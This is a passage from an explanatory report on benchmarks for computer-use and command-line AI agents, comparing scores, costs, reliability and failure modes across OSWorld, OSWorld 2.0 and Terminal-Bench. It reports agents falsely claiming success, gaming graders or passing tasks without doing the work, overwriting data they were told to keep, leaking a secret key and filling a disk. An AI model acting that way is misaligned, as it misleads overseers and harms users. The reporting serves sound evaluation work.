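Dong and colleagues found something similar when they diagnosed the 122 genuine failures in their audit. The most common problem was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 29.5% of cases. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing that there were none. Errors in carrying out a sensible plan, including misplaced clicks, accounted for only 13.9%. In the original OSWorld study, misplaced clicks were by far the most common error. The two studies used different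 agents and categories, and the two AI models agreed only moderately on the diagnoses, but the change fits with models generally getting better at clicking on the right thing.

### Unfamiliar software

OpenComputer also tests how well OSWorld scores carry over to other tasks. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 programs and average about seven checks each. The table compares published OSWorld-Verified scores with the results Wei and colleagues measured on OpenComputer.

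| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, strict completion | OpenComputer, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |

GPT-5.4 lost about 7 points, while GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in computer use, lost nearly 47. Part of the small model's drop comes from the test design, because the task generator discarded short and simple tasks, and strict completion over seven checks lowers a weak model's score much more than a strong one's. The full drop therefore can't be taken as evidence that the small model had learned OSWorld and little else.

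The difficulty of the new tasks can't easily explain the whole drop. GUI-OWL and Qwen-3.5-27B were within 4 points of each other on OSWorld, yet Qwen completed more than five times as many of the new tasks. EvoCUA started 6 points behind GUI-OWL and finished ahead. OSWorld scores in the fifties are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do in other programs, and small specialised models seem especially likely to do worse than their scores suggest.

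The same pattern appears on OSWorld-Pro. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, above the students, but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. It did worst, at 10.1%, on tasks set in versions of Linux and desktop layouts that OSWorld doesn't use. Wang and colleagues suggest that training environments rarely include these systems because they have little commercial value. That is plausible, but only 39% of MiniMax's clicks made progress, and it even missed the button for closing a window. A model that clicks that badly could hardly have scored 75% on OSWorld, so a mismatch between the model and the test setup may partly explain the low scores.

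The best models' scores fell by only about 7 or 8 points on harder tasks in less familiar software, which suggests that most of their skill is general. Neither study gave the new tasks to people, so neither shows whether the agents would still beat the students on them.

The choice of interface also affects score and speed. On 343 OpenComputer tasks suited to typed commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% through the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% from the command line, averaging 141 seconds. A user who has many tasks and can easily catch failures might well prefer the command line.

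### An earlier warning about browser agents

Browser agents had already scored high and then done disappointingly on retests. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately crude agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

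They then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started each agent on the relevant site, told it not to use Google, and had at least two people grade each run. OpenAI's Operator did best, completing 61% of the tasks. Apart from Operator and Claude 3.7, the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Scores on the new test have since risen as high as the ones that prompted the warning. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, lists 97% for its own product and 93% for GPT-5.4. Browser Use has published its data, but OpenAI has not released the judge, harness or task-level results behind its score.

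Results also depend heavily on who runs the test and who grades it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses, and the best scored 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the old SeeAct harness. Steel.dev lists Yutori's Navigator at 78.7% when people graded it and 64.7% under WebJudge, the AI judge that Xue and colleagues built. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% with human grading and 57.3% with WebJudge. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the test, keeps separate leaderboards for human and AI grading.

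In the original tests, WebJudge agreed with people on only about 85% of runs, but its estimate of an agent's success rate was off by just 3.8 points on average, so most of its false passes and false failures must have cancelled out. For Navigator and Gemini, they evidently didn't. WebJudge's estimate can therefore be accurate for some agents despite many wrong verdicts, but those errors may not cancel out for the next agent.

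Browser agents have almost certainly improved, since even Navigator's lower score is above the 61% that human graders gave Operator. But the difference between 93% and 97% is too small to trust without knowing how each was graded.

### Tasks that users bring

All these tests use tasks chosen in advance. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write their own. A user sets up a Windows or Linux desktop and writes an instruction, and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, picks a winner, and says whether each agent completed the task correctly. The published ranking covers 12 agents, most of them released in 2025 or earlier, and uses 2,201 votes from 1,058 people.

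Claude Sonnet 4 came first, followed closely by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users judged that each had completed about 52% of its tasks. CoAct-1 came fifth, with 41.8% correct, although it had scored 17 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld. The Arena team attributes such reversals partly to tool use. Agents that could run code did well on scripted tests, but on users' tasks they often picked the wrong tool or misused it. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, though, so its exact rank is uncertain.

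Users rewarded correctness most, but they also cared about how the agent worked. Operator ranked above CoAct-1 despite completing fewer tasks correctly (37.4%). Users favoured agents that recovered from mistakes, made useful partial progress, and asked a question when the instruction was unclear. Ordinary benchmarks give no credit for a good question and may penalise an agent that stops to ask one.

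The votes also have weaknesses. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants, and people who invent a task for a study may not choose one they would really delegate. A user watching a recording could also miss the kind of error that fooled the AI judge in OpenComputer. When three new people labelled each of 100 runs, their agreement was moderate to strong, so the judgments are fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong.

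### The same task, run again

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*, the web page for the leaderboard's browser results, says that the group has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. (It also warns, in a notice of October 2026, that its published costs are too high because the software counted some responses twice.)

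If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all *k* runs with probability *p*^*k*. An agent that prepares a daily report correctly 95% of the time would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 working days without a failure.

This formula doesn't work for a benchmark average. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each OSWorld task. The agents succeeded on all three runs far more often than the formula predicts.

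| Model | Average success on one run | Predicted for all three runs (*p*³) | Actual for all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, in the Agent S3 framework | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

The formula's prediction is too low because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always completes 60% of the tasks and completes each of the others a quarter of the time. Its average is 70%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 34% of the tasks in all three runs (0.7³). But it will complete all of the easy tasks and 1.6% of the others (0.25³) in all three runs, for a total of 60.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results look much like this. Runs of the same task can also all fail for a shared reason, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty verifier.

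So on some tasks an agent with a 70% average is more dependable than the formula suggests, and on others it is much less dependable. Over ten runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, which means it completed about 42% on some runs but not others. One success on a task in that group is weak evidence that the agent will complete it again.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried several ways to make agents more consistent. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words helped two smaller models and hurt a third. Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks completed on all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. The rewritten instructions drew on the checking scripts, so some of this gain may come from telling the agent what the verifier checked for, but a user who knows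 exactly what they want can also spell it out. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Results also vary between training runs, which affects claims that a new method has improved an agent. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeatedly trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Holo3 to correct specific mistakes, such as failing to click the "Remote" filter on a copy of a job site. After five training runs with the same method, the resulting models clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test screens. Teaching the model to stop after finishing a task was much more reliable, averaging 97%.

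Almost none of this variation came from the testing, because a given trained model gave the same answers on every retest. This doesn't conflict with the OSWorld results, because Sahu and Pandey measured single actions on saved screens, where small differences can't build up over a long task.

They estimate that with this much variation between training runs, a real improvement of 7.7 points would look like a decline 33% to 44% of the time if developers compared only one run of each version. The estimate uses the least stable of their tasks, so it's closer to a worst case than a typical one. In an earlier draft, they had themselves reported that training could not fix the "Remote" click at all, based on a run that turned out to be unlucky. In another test, on complete tasks, the same setup scored 5 out of 5 and then 0 out of 5, because the server was reloading the model before every attempt.

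## OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take people hours

Most of the tasks in the tests so far take a person a few minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a successor to OSWorld with 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In the first round of testing, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, finished about a fifth of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the original OSWorld.

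### The jobs

A job in *OSWorld 2.0* ends with a finished product, such as a submitted visa application, an edited video or a 3D model of a machine part. About three quarters of the jobs involve more than one program or website. Live websites had caused much of the trouble with the first OSWorld, so XLANG Lab built 31 sites of its own, including copies of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. These sites start every run in the same state, and their layout never changes. Most have new names (the Gmail copy is MailHub) so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail.

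In ten of the jobs, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In six, something important is missing or wrong, and the agent is supposed to stop and ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. In another six, parts of the screen keep moving, such as a pop-up that drifts around the page.

Each job has an average of 27.25 checks. They examine only the final state of the machine, so the agent can work in any order. Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said in a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0* that the checks carry different weights. Getting the fact on which the whole job depends right might earn much more credit than entering a name correctly. A language model handles the checks that code can't, such as whether an email suits its context. These checks account for 11.53% of the total score, and the model agreed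 with people on 98.5% of those XLANG Lab tested it on.

Researchers wrote the jobs to resemble professional work, rather than sampling real work. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials and documentation. Yuan said that specialist software for medicine, law and finance would have to wait for a later version.

### One expense claim

One job is to claim back the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent has to file the claim in a copy of a corporate expenses system, following a policy document that is already open. *OSWorld 2.0* traces a run that took 493 steps:

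1. The agent scrolls through the policy to find the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. It goes through the receipts in the inbox. One from Airbnb lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
3. The form needs an employee number and a cost centre, which appear in neither the instruction nor the emails. At step 139, the agent opens an old claim and finds them there.
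4. At step 249, it filters the bank's transactions by travel and matches two flights and two Airbnb stays to the receipts.
5. It writes a Python script that assembles the evidence into three Word documents.
6. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

Midway through the job, an email arrives that changes one of the figures. The job also includes an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

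This run got a partial score of 76% but a strict score of zero, because the agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. A finance office might well send the claim back.

### No human score

Before each job entered the benchmark, two people worked through it from start to finish to check that it was possible and that the scoring made sense. XLANG Lab did not publish their success rate, so the benchmark can't support a claim that agents match humans. Even a published rate would be a poor baseline, because these people were reviewing the instructions and scoring rules as they worked.

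The human times are also rough. Each of the two annotators gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints.

People would not necessarily score close to 100%. Someone who got each of 27 checks right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would strictly complete 58% of the jobs. At 95% per check, they would complete 25%. The students failed more than a quarter of the original OSWorld tasks, which were far shorter. An agent that strictly completes 40% of these jobs could therefore be better or worse than a typical office worker.

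### The first results

XLANG Lab tested seven models with a limit of 500 steps, nearly all at their highest reasoning setting. The last column of the table shows the average model cost per finished job, calculated by dividing the cost of an attempt by the strict completion rate.

| Model | Strict | Partial | Cost per attempt | Steps | Cost per finished job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 103 | $351 |
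| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | 161 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | 318 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 95 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 253 | $269 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | 179 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 327 | $52 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | 174 | $136 |

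None of these agents was a bargain compared with a person, whose time would cost $48 for 1.6 hours at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. The unpaid work of checking results matters most for MiniMax M3, which looks cheap per finished job but failed 19 times out of 20.

OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 jobs, so a score near 20% has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 with batching is about three jobs, which is weak evidence that Opus 4.8, at twice the cost, is better at this work.

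### What a larger budget bought

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, each further point of strict completion takes more tokens than the last. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per job to reach 13.0%, or a little under 3,000 per point. Opus 4.7 used 150,000 to reach 18.2%, which is about 22,000 extra tokens for each point gained over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 used 224,000 to reach 20.6%, or about 31,000 extra tokens for each point gained over Opus 4.7.

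This comparison covers three different models, so it can't isolate the effect of compute. Opus 4.8 might do better than GPT-5.5 because it writes more, because of how Anthropic trained it, or both. Output tokens are also a poor guide to cost. Opus 4.7 wrote four times as many as GPT-5.5 but cost only about a third more per attempt and slightly less per finished job.

Runs of the same model with different step budgets are better evidence. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, lists such runs on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The costs below for 150 and 300 steps are the price of a full run divided by 108.

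| Model | Measure | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| | Partial | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| | Cost per attempt | $17.40 | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | Strict | 4.6% | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| | Partial | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| | Cost per attempt | $9.50 | $22.90 | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Strict | 4.6% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
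| | Partial | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| | Cost per attempt | $7.40 | $15.90 | $22.30 |

GPT-5.5's line is flat because a higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops early. It averaged only 95 steps, since it put several actions in each one, and it ran short of steps or time on just one job. In most of its runs, it stopped on its own with important work unfinished or unchecked, so it might have done better if it had continued.

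With 300 steps instead of 150, Opus 4.7 finished nine more jobs, and the full run cost about $1,440 more. Going from 300 steps to 500 added about another $1,400, and the model finished only one more job, although its partial score rose by nine points. The exact counts would probably change on a rerun, but the pattern supports XLANG Lab's view that extra computation raised these models' partial credit more than the number of jobs they finished.

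Raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning effort from medium to max had a similar effect. Its cost per attempt rose from $14.40 to $22.30 and its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its strict completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one job.

Newer models also gain from extra steps, though the gains shrink as steps are added. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the company's own Navigator n2 with partial scores of 45.5% at 150 steps, 62.0% at 300 and 65.2% at 500.

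### Longer jobs

Strict completion also falls as the jobs get longer. The columns of this table group the jobs by estimated human time.

| Model | Under 45 min (25 jobs) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | 163–360 min (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
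| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The last column covers only 17 jobs, so its zeros are not conclusive. An agent that could finish one in ten such jobs would still have a 17% chance of finishing none of them. But GPT-5.5 finished about a fifth of the jobs under 137 minutes and only one of the 38 longer ones, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Short jobs can be hard for agents too. Of the jobs that XLANG Lab estimated would take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard, meaning that five models averaged a partial score below 30%. Only 11% were easy, with an average above 70%. Many of the hard short jobs depend on quick reactions or on judging a picture or video by eye.

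### How the June models failed

In one task, the agent acts as an accountant filling in purchase orders according to rules a manager has posted in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message, work out which of its earlier entries are now wrong, and fix them.

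GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this job. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval for a colleague's Salesforce request. XLANG Lab thinks the contrast is typical. GPT-5.5 tends to bypass the program and work on the file or the page's code, which is quick but can break rules that apply inside the program. Opus 4.7 works more through the on-screen interface but loses track of details during its long runs.

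*Lost constraints* are failures to follow a requirement the agent has read, such as a file format or a naming rule. Agents keep much of what they learn in their running reasoning, so a figure from an early step can be missing or wrong by step 300. Yuan said this is why agents often handle the hardest part of a job correctly and then get a simple number wrong.

Hidden state is information that a job needs but that neither the instruction nor any obvious source provides, like the employee number in the expense claim. Forty-three of the jobs involve it. Agents also have trouble when sources conflict. In an example from Yuan's talk, an agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. Two seats look adjacent on the chart, but their identifiers in the page's code show that they aren't.

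Agents miss messages because they tend to settle on a plan early and treat later messages as irrelevant. A related problem is that they are reluctant to ask questions. In one task, the agent has to complete a student visa form, but the bank certificate shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the form anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped, asked for a new certificate, and questioned the replacement too because its details looked suspicious.

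The most common of these failures was probably skipping a check. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models, including its own, and people reviewed the labels. Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of runs ended too early or with a false report of success. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest at handling hidden state and changing requirements. The raw scores don't fit this very well. Opus 4.7 finished 18.6% of the hidden-state jobs, against 13.9% overall, and it and GPT-5.5 each finished three of the ten jobs in which messages arrive midway. XLANG Lab notes that raw scores can mislead, because an agent may fail before it reaches the difficult part or find a way around it, so it relies on a reading of where each run went wrong. These failures clearly happen often, but it is less certain that they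 are what makes the benchmark hard.

Faults in the benchmark may also explain some of the recorded failures. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs are labeled as having a plausible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or the scoring code recorded. In the visa job, Opus 4.7 lost its remaining points because of a fault in the checker. Such a label doesn't mean that the agent succeeded, but the June scores could be several points too low.

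Strict completion can also overstate how well an agent did, because the score doesn't include the safety checks. One agent pushed a project to GitLab, as asked, but published a secret key along with it. Another saw the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, and filled it by downloading 372 megabytes of audio.

### Scores since June

Later models have done much better, but the published results come from different versions of the benchmark. XLANG Lab issued new tasks and grading on 8 August 2026 and says scores are comparable only within one release. Some companies also use only the offline set, the tasks that work without internet access.

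| Model | Strict | Partial | Version and tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading, Anthropic |
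| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | August release, offline set, OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% | Version 2.1, offline set, Anthropic's table |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 87.2% | Version 2.1, offline set, Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | Version 2.1, offline set, Anthropic |

Steel.dev, which lists many of these figures, ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full. The same agent can therefore look close to solving the benchmark on Steel.dev and mediocre on Epoch AI.

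The cost per finished job has also fallen. Simular, whose staff helped build the benchmark, reports that its Sai agent costs $15.70 per attempt. At 28.3% strict completion, that is about $56 per finished job, less than a third of the lowest figure for any Opus or GPT model in June. Speed has improved too, with OpenAI estimating about 40 minutes per job for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these estimates rely on simulated delays.

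Fable 5.1's 77.9% is hard to compare with earlier scores because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.6%, which Steel.dev takes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published on 24 July, before the August release. Opus 5 then scored 75.4% in the September launch table for Fable 5.1, as reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. Fable 5, an older model, rose from 66.1% to 72.9% between the same two sources. The changes therefore seem to have added about five to seven points, and Fable 5.1's real lead over Opus 5 was nearer to 2.5 points than to seven. However, Anthropic's safeguards interrupted both Fable models on certain tasks, which then scored zero.

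The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show the same problem. OpenAI reported 72.6% on the offline set of the August release, and Anthropic lists 79.5% on the offline set of version 2.1. Both companies say they used the best or highest effort setting, so effort probably doesn't explain the difference. It could come from the revised benchmark, the grading, the harness or ordinary variation between runs.

For the same reason, Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 should be measured on version 2.1, where both models have scores. The gap there is 5.8 points (89.3% and 83.5%), rather than the 11 points you get by comparing 89.3% with Fable 5.1's 77.9%.

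The launch tables for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't include strict scores, but a rough estimate is possible for Fable 5.2. Among the three Claude models in the September table, strict completion rose by about 1.1 points for each extra point of partial score. That rate has to rise eventually, because an agent with a perfect partial score also has a perfect strict score. On a straight line from Fable 5.1 to perfect scores on both measures, strict completion rises by 2.6 points for each partial point. At these two rates, an improvement of 5.8 partial points would give Fable 5.2 between 48% and 57% strict completion on the August jobs. This assumes that the gain on version 2.1 carries over to those jobs, which nobody has shown.

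### Two results for Opus 5

Snorkel's leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at every effort level, with identical labels. At max effort, one entry scores 44.33% under strict scoring and 77.67% with partial credit, while the other scores 31.43% and 68.31%. Steel.dev identifies the lower scores as Snorkel's own run.

The higher pair of scores seems to come from a run with missing results. The strict score of 44.33% matches 43 of 97 jobs, but no whole number of jobs out of 108. The scores at high and medium effort, 36.89% and 33.01%, match 38 and 34 of 103 jobs. The number of scored jobs apparently varied, which would happen if runs that crashed or produced no score were left out of the average. Counting the 11 missing jobs at max effort as failures would reduce the scores to 39.8% strict and 69.8% partial.

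That brings the two partial scores within 1.5 points, but leaves a gap of about eight points in strict completion, which different releases or graders might explain. The lower pair of scores is safer to quote because its tester is known. The 44.33% is poor evidence that Opus 5 finishes more jobs than Fable 5.1.

Opus 5 finished more jobs with extra effort. Strict completion rose from 19% or 22% at low effort to 31% or 44% at max, a gain of at least nine points whichever entries belong together. This comparison within one model goes against the June finding that more computation mostly increased partial credit. That finding may have been about models that couldn't yet use the extra reasoning well.

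### Solved, or far from it?

In July 2026, Steelman Labs published a post titled "Computer use is far from solved", and in September Leon Furze published one titled "Computer Using AI is Solved". The July title fits the results on hours-long work well. Opus 5, the best single model that month, strictly completed 31% of the jobs in Snorkel's run, and Fable 5.1, new in September, finished 42% even with Anthropic's modifications. The September title fits the original OSWorld better, where several models had passed 80%.

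But "far from solved" was quickly becoming outdated. MiniMax's strict completion rate rose from 4.6% with M3 to 26.9% with M3.1 Flash. The title of Snorkel's write-up of Yuan's talk, published on 3 September, still said that agents fail four out of five tasks, although the best agent was by then failing about three out of five.

Fable 5.1 also got further on the jobs it failed, earning 62% of the credit on average, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 in June. A person taking over from Fable 5.1 would usually have less left to do, provided they could tell which parts were wrong.

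It is harder to say which of the June failures persist. Yuan's September talk listed missing information, perception, verification and memory, but the detailed analysis behind that list covers the older models. OpenAI says that Astra keeps track of earlier requirements when new ones arrive, and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. It also reports misbehaviour in 2.4% of cases on its internal computer-use safety test, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 questions and verifies its own work. These claims are plausible but hard to check, because neither company has published a count of lost constraints or missed messages on these jobs. Models were probably still skipping checks in September, because a model that reliably compared its work with the instructions would not earn 78% of the credit while finishing only 42% of the jobs.

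Moving screens will probably remain difficult for any agent that has to process what is on the screen before acting, because a pop-up can move in the meantime. Faster models will miss less often. Some agents also get around the problem by writing code. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game with a script that read the screen and pressed the keys.

The published scores for newer models don't show how well those models do on the longest jobs. The 70 jobs that take a person less than 137 minutes make up 65% of the benchmark, so a model could finish all of those, fail every longer one, and still have a higher strict score than any reported so far.

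## Terminal-Bench and cyber ranges: command-line work and token budgets

Both versions of OSWorld give the agent a screen, though it often types commands instead. Terminal-Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched in May 2025, gives it only a command line. The tasks are jobs for programmers, system administrators and scientists, such as configuring a web server or training a text classifier. Most office workers couldn't start on them, so "human-level" has to mean something different here than it does for OSWorld. Researchers have also tested command-line agents with a wide range of budgets, so the results are useful evidence of how much extra computation helps.

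### One task from start to finish

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a Terminal-Bench task into five parts: a container (a sealed-off Linux system that starts in the same state every time), a written instruction, a set of tests, a reference solution that passes them, and limits on time, memory and processors. Terminal-Bench's own harness, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the run (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026).

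One task, query-optimize, asks the agent to make a slow database query run faster. A run might go roughly like this, with the details invented for illustration:

1. The agent lists the files, finds the database and the slow query, and prints the query.
2. It runs the query with a timer and saves the output for later comparison.
3. It asks the database how it carries out the query, and learns that it rereads a large table for every row.
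4. It writes a version that reads the table once, and confirms that the output matches and arrives sooner.
5. It saves the new query and stops, and the tests start.

According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests check only the final state of the container, so the agent can get there by any route. But in version 2.0 the tests for this task also required the database file to be byte-for-byte identical to the original, which the instruction didn't mention. An agent that sped up the query by adding an index, a standard method, would have changed the file and failed. The repaired instruction states the rule. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) describes a different fault in the same task, where the instruction specified one dialect of the query language and the tests required another.

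### What each version changed

Some tasks in version 1.0 stopped working as the outside world changed. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the example of a task that involved downloading from YouTube, whose bot defences kept changing. Merrill and Shaw released version 2.0 with harder tasks and much more checking, but the audit by Buchanan and colleagues still led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks.

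In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve tasks had broken because of an outside change, such as one to a software package, and eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power. Some tasks had more than one fault. Five tasks accounted for most of the change in pass rates. One requires a single program that works in both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. Agents had often been writing valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

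| Version | Tasks | Main change | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Nov 2025 | 89 | harder tasks, more checking | GPT-5.4, 76.0% |
| 2.1, May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | GPT-5.5, 83.4% |
| 3.0, Jul 2026 | 74 | new and much harder tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.4% |
| 4.0, Aug 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 repaired, longer time limits | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% |
| 4.1, by Nov 2026 | 66 | updated tests | Copilot Fusion, 71.2% |

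By mid-2026, several models had passed 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% on the official leaderboard. In October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, with each task costing about 50 cents and taking about six minutes.

Version 3.0 requires agents to produce a wider range of work, including computer-aided designs, musical scores, chip designs and formal proofs. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on the new tasks, according to Terminal-Bench. The tests also moved to a separate container, to make it harder for an agent to tamper with its own grading. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and found that frontier models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work. Terminal-Bench's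 *Leaderboard integrity update* says that some agents on the 2.0 leaderboard had passed tasks by finding solutions on the internet.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task so that frontier models will rarely run out of time. It also drops two tasks that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems.

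These changes make it easy to overstate the progress since July. The best score rose from about 34% on version 3.0 to 64.8% on version 4.0, but Fable 5 itself went from 33.8% to 44.5%, so about ten points of the rise may come from the revised test or different settings. The size of this effect seems to vary by model, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained only about three points. It is safer to compare models within version 4.0, where Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 13 points.

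The scores and total costs below come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, as of October 2026. All the scores are multiples of 1/330, which implies five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. The per-attempt figures assume that the totals cover all five attempts.

| Model | Score | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 24 million | $14.20 | $22 |
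| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 59 million | $22.10 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 4.5 million | $10.00 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 4.5 million | $1.80 | $3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 8 million | $18.80 | $32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 65 million | $29.10 | $234 |

Higher spending did not make up for a weaker model. Sonnet 5 used the most tokens and money in the table but solved only an eighth of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September, matched the score GPT-6 Astra got a few weeks earlier, at less than a fifth of the price.

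Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, had newer leaders in late November: Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Snorkel AI lists the same Kimi model at 60.9%. Because the two testers' scores for one model differ by about six points, the order of the top five means little. On version 4.1, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists Copilot Fusion first at 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each.

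### The harness and the clock

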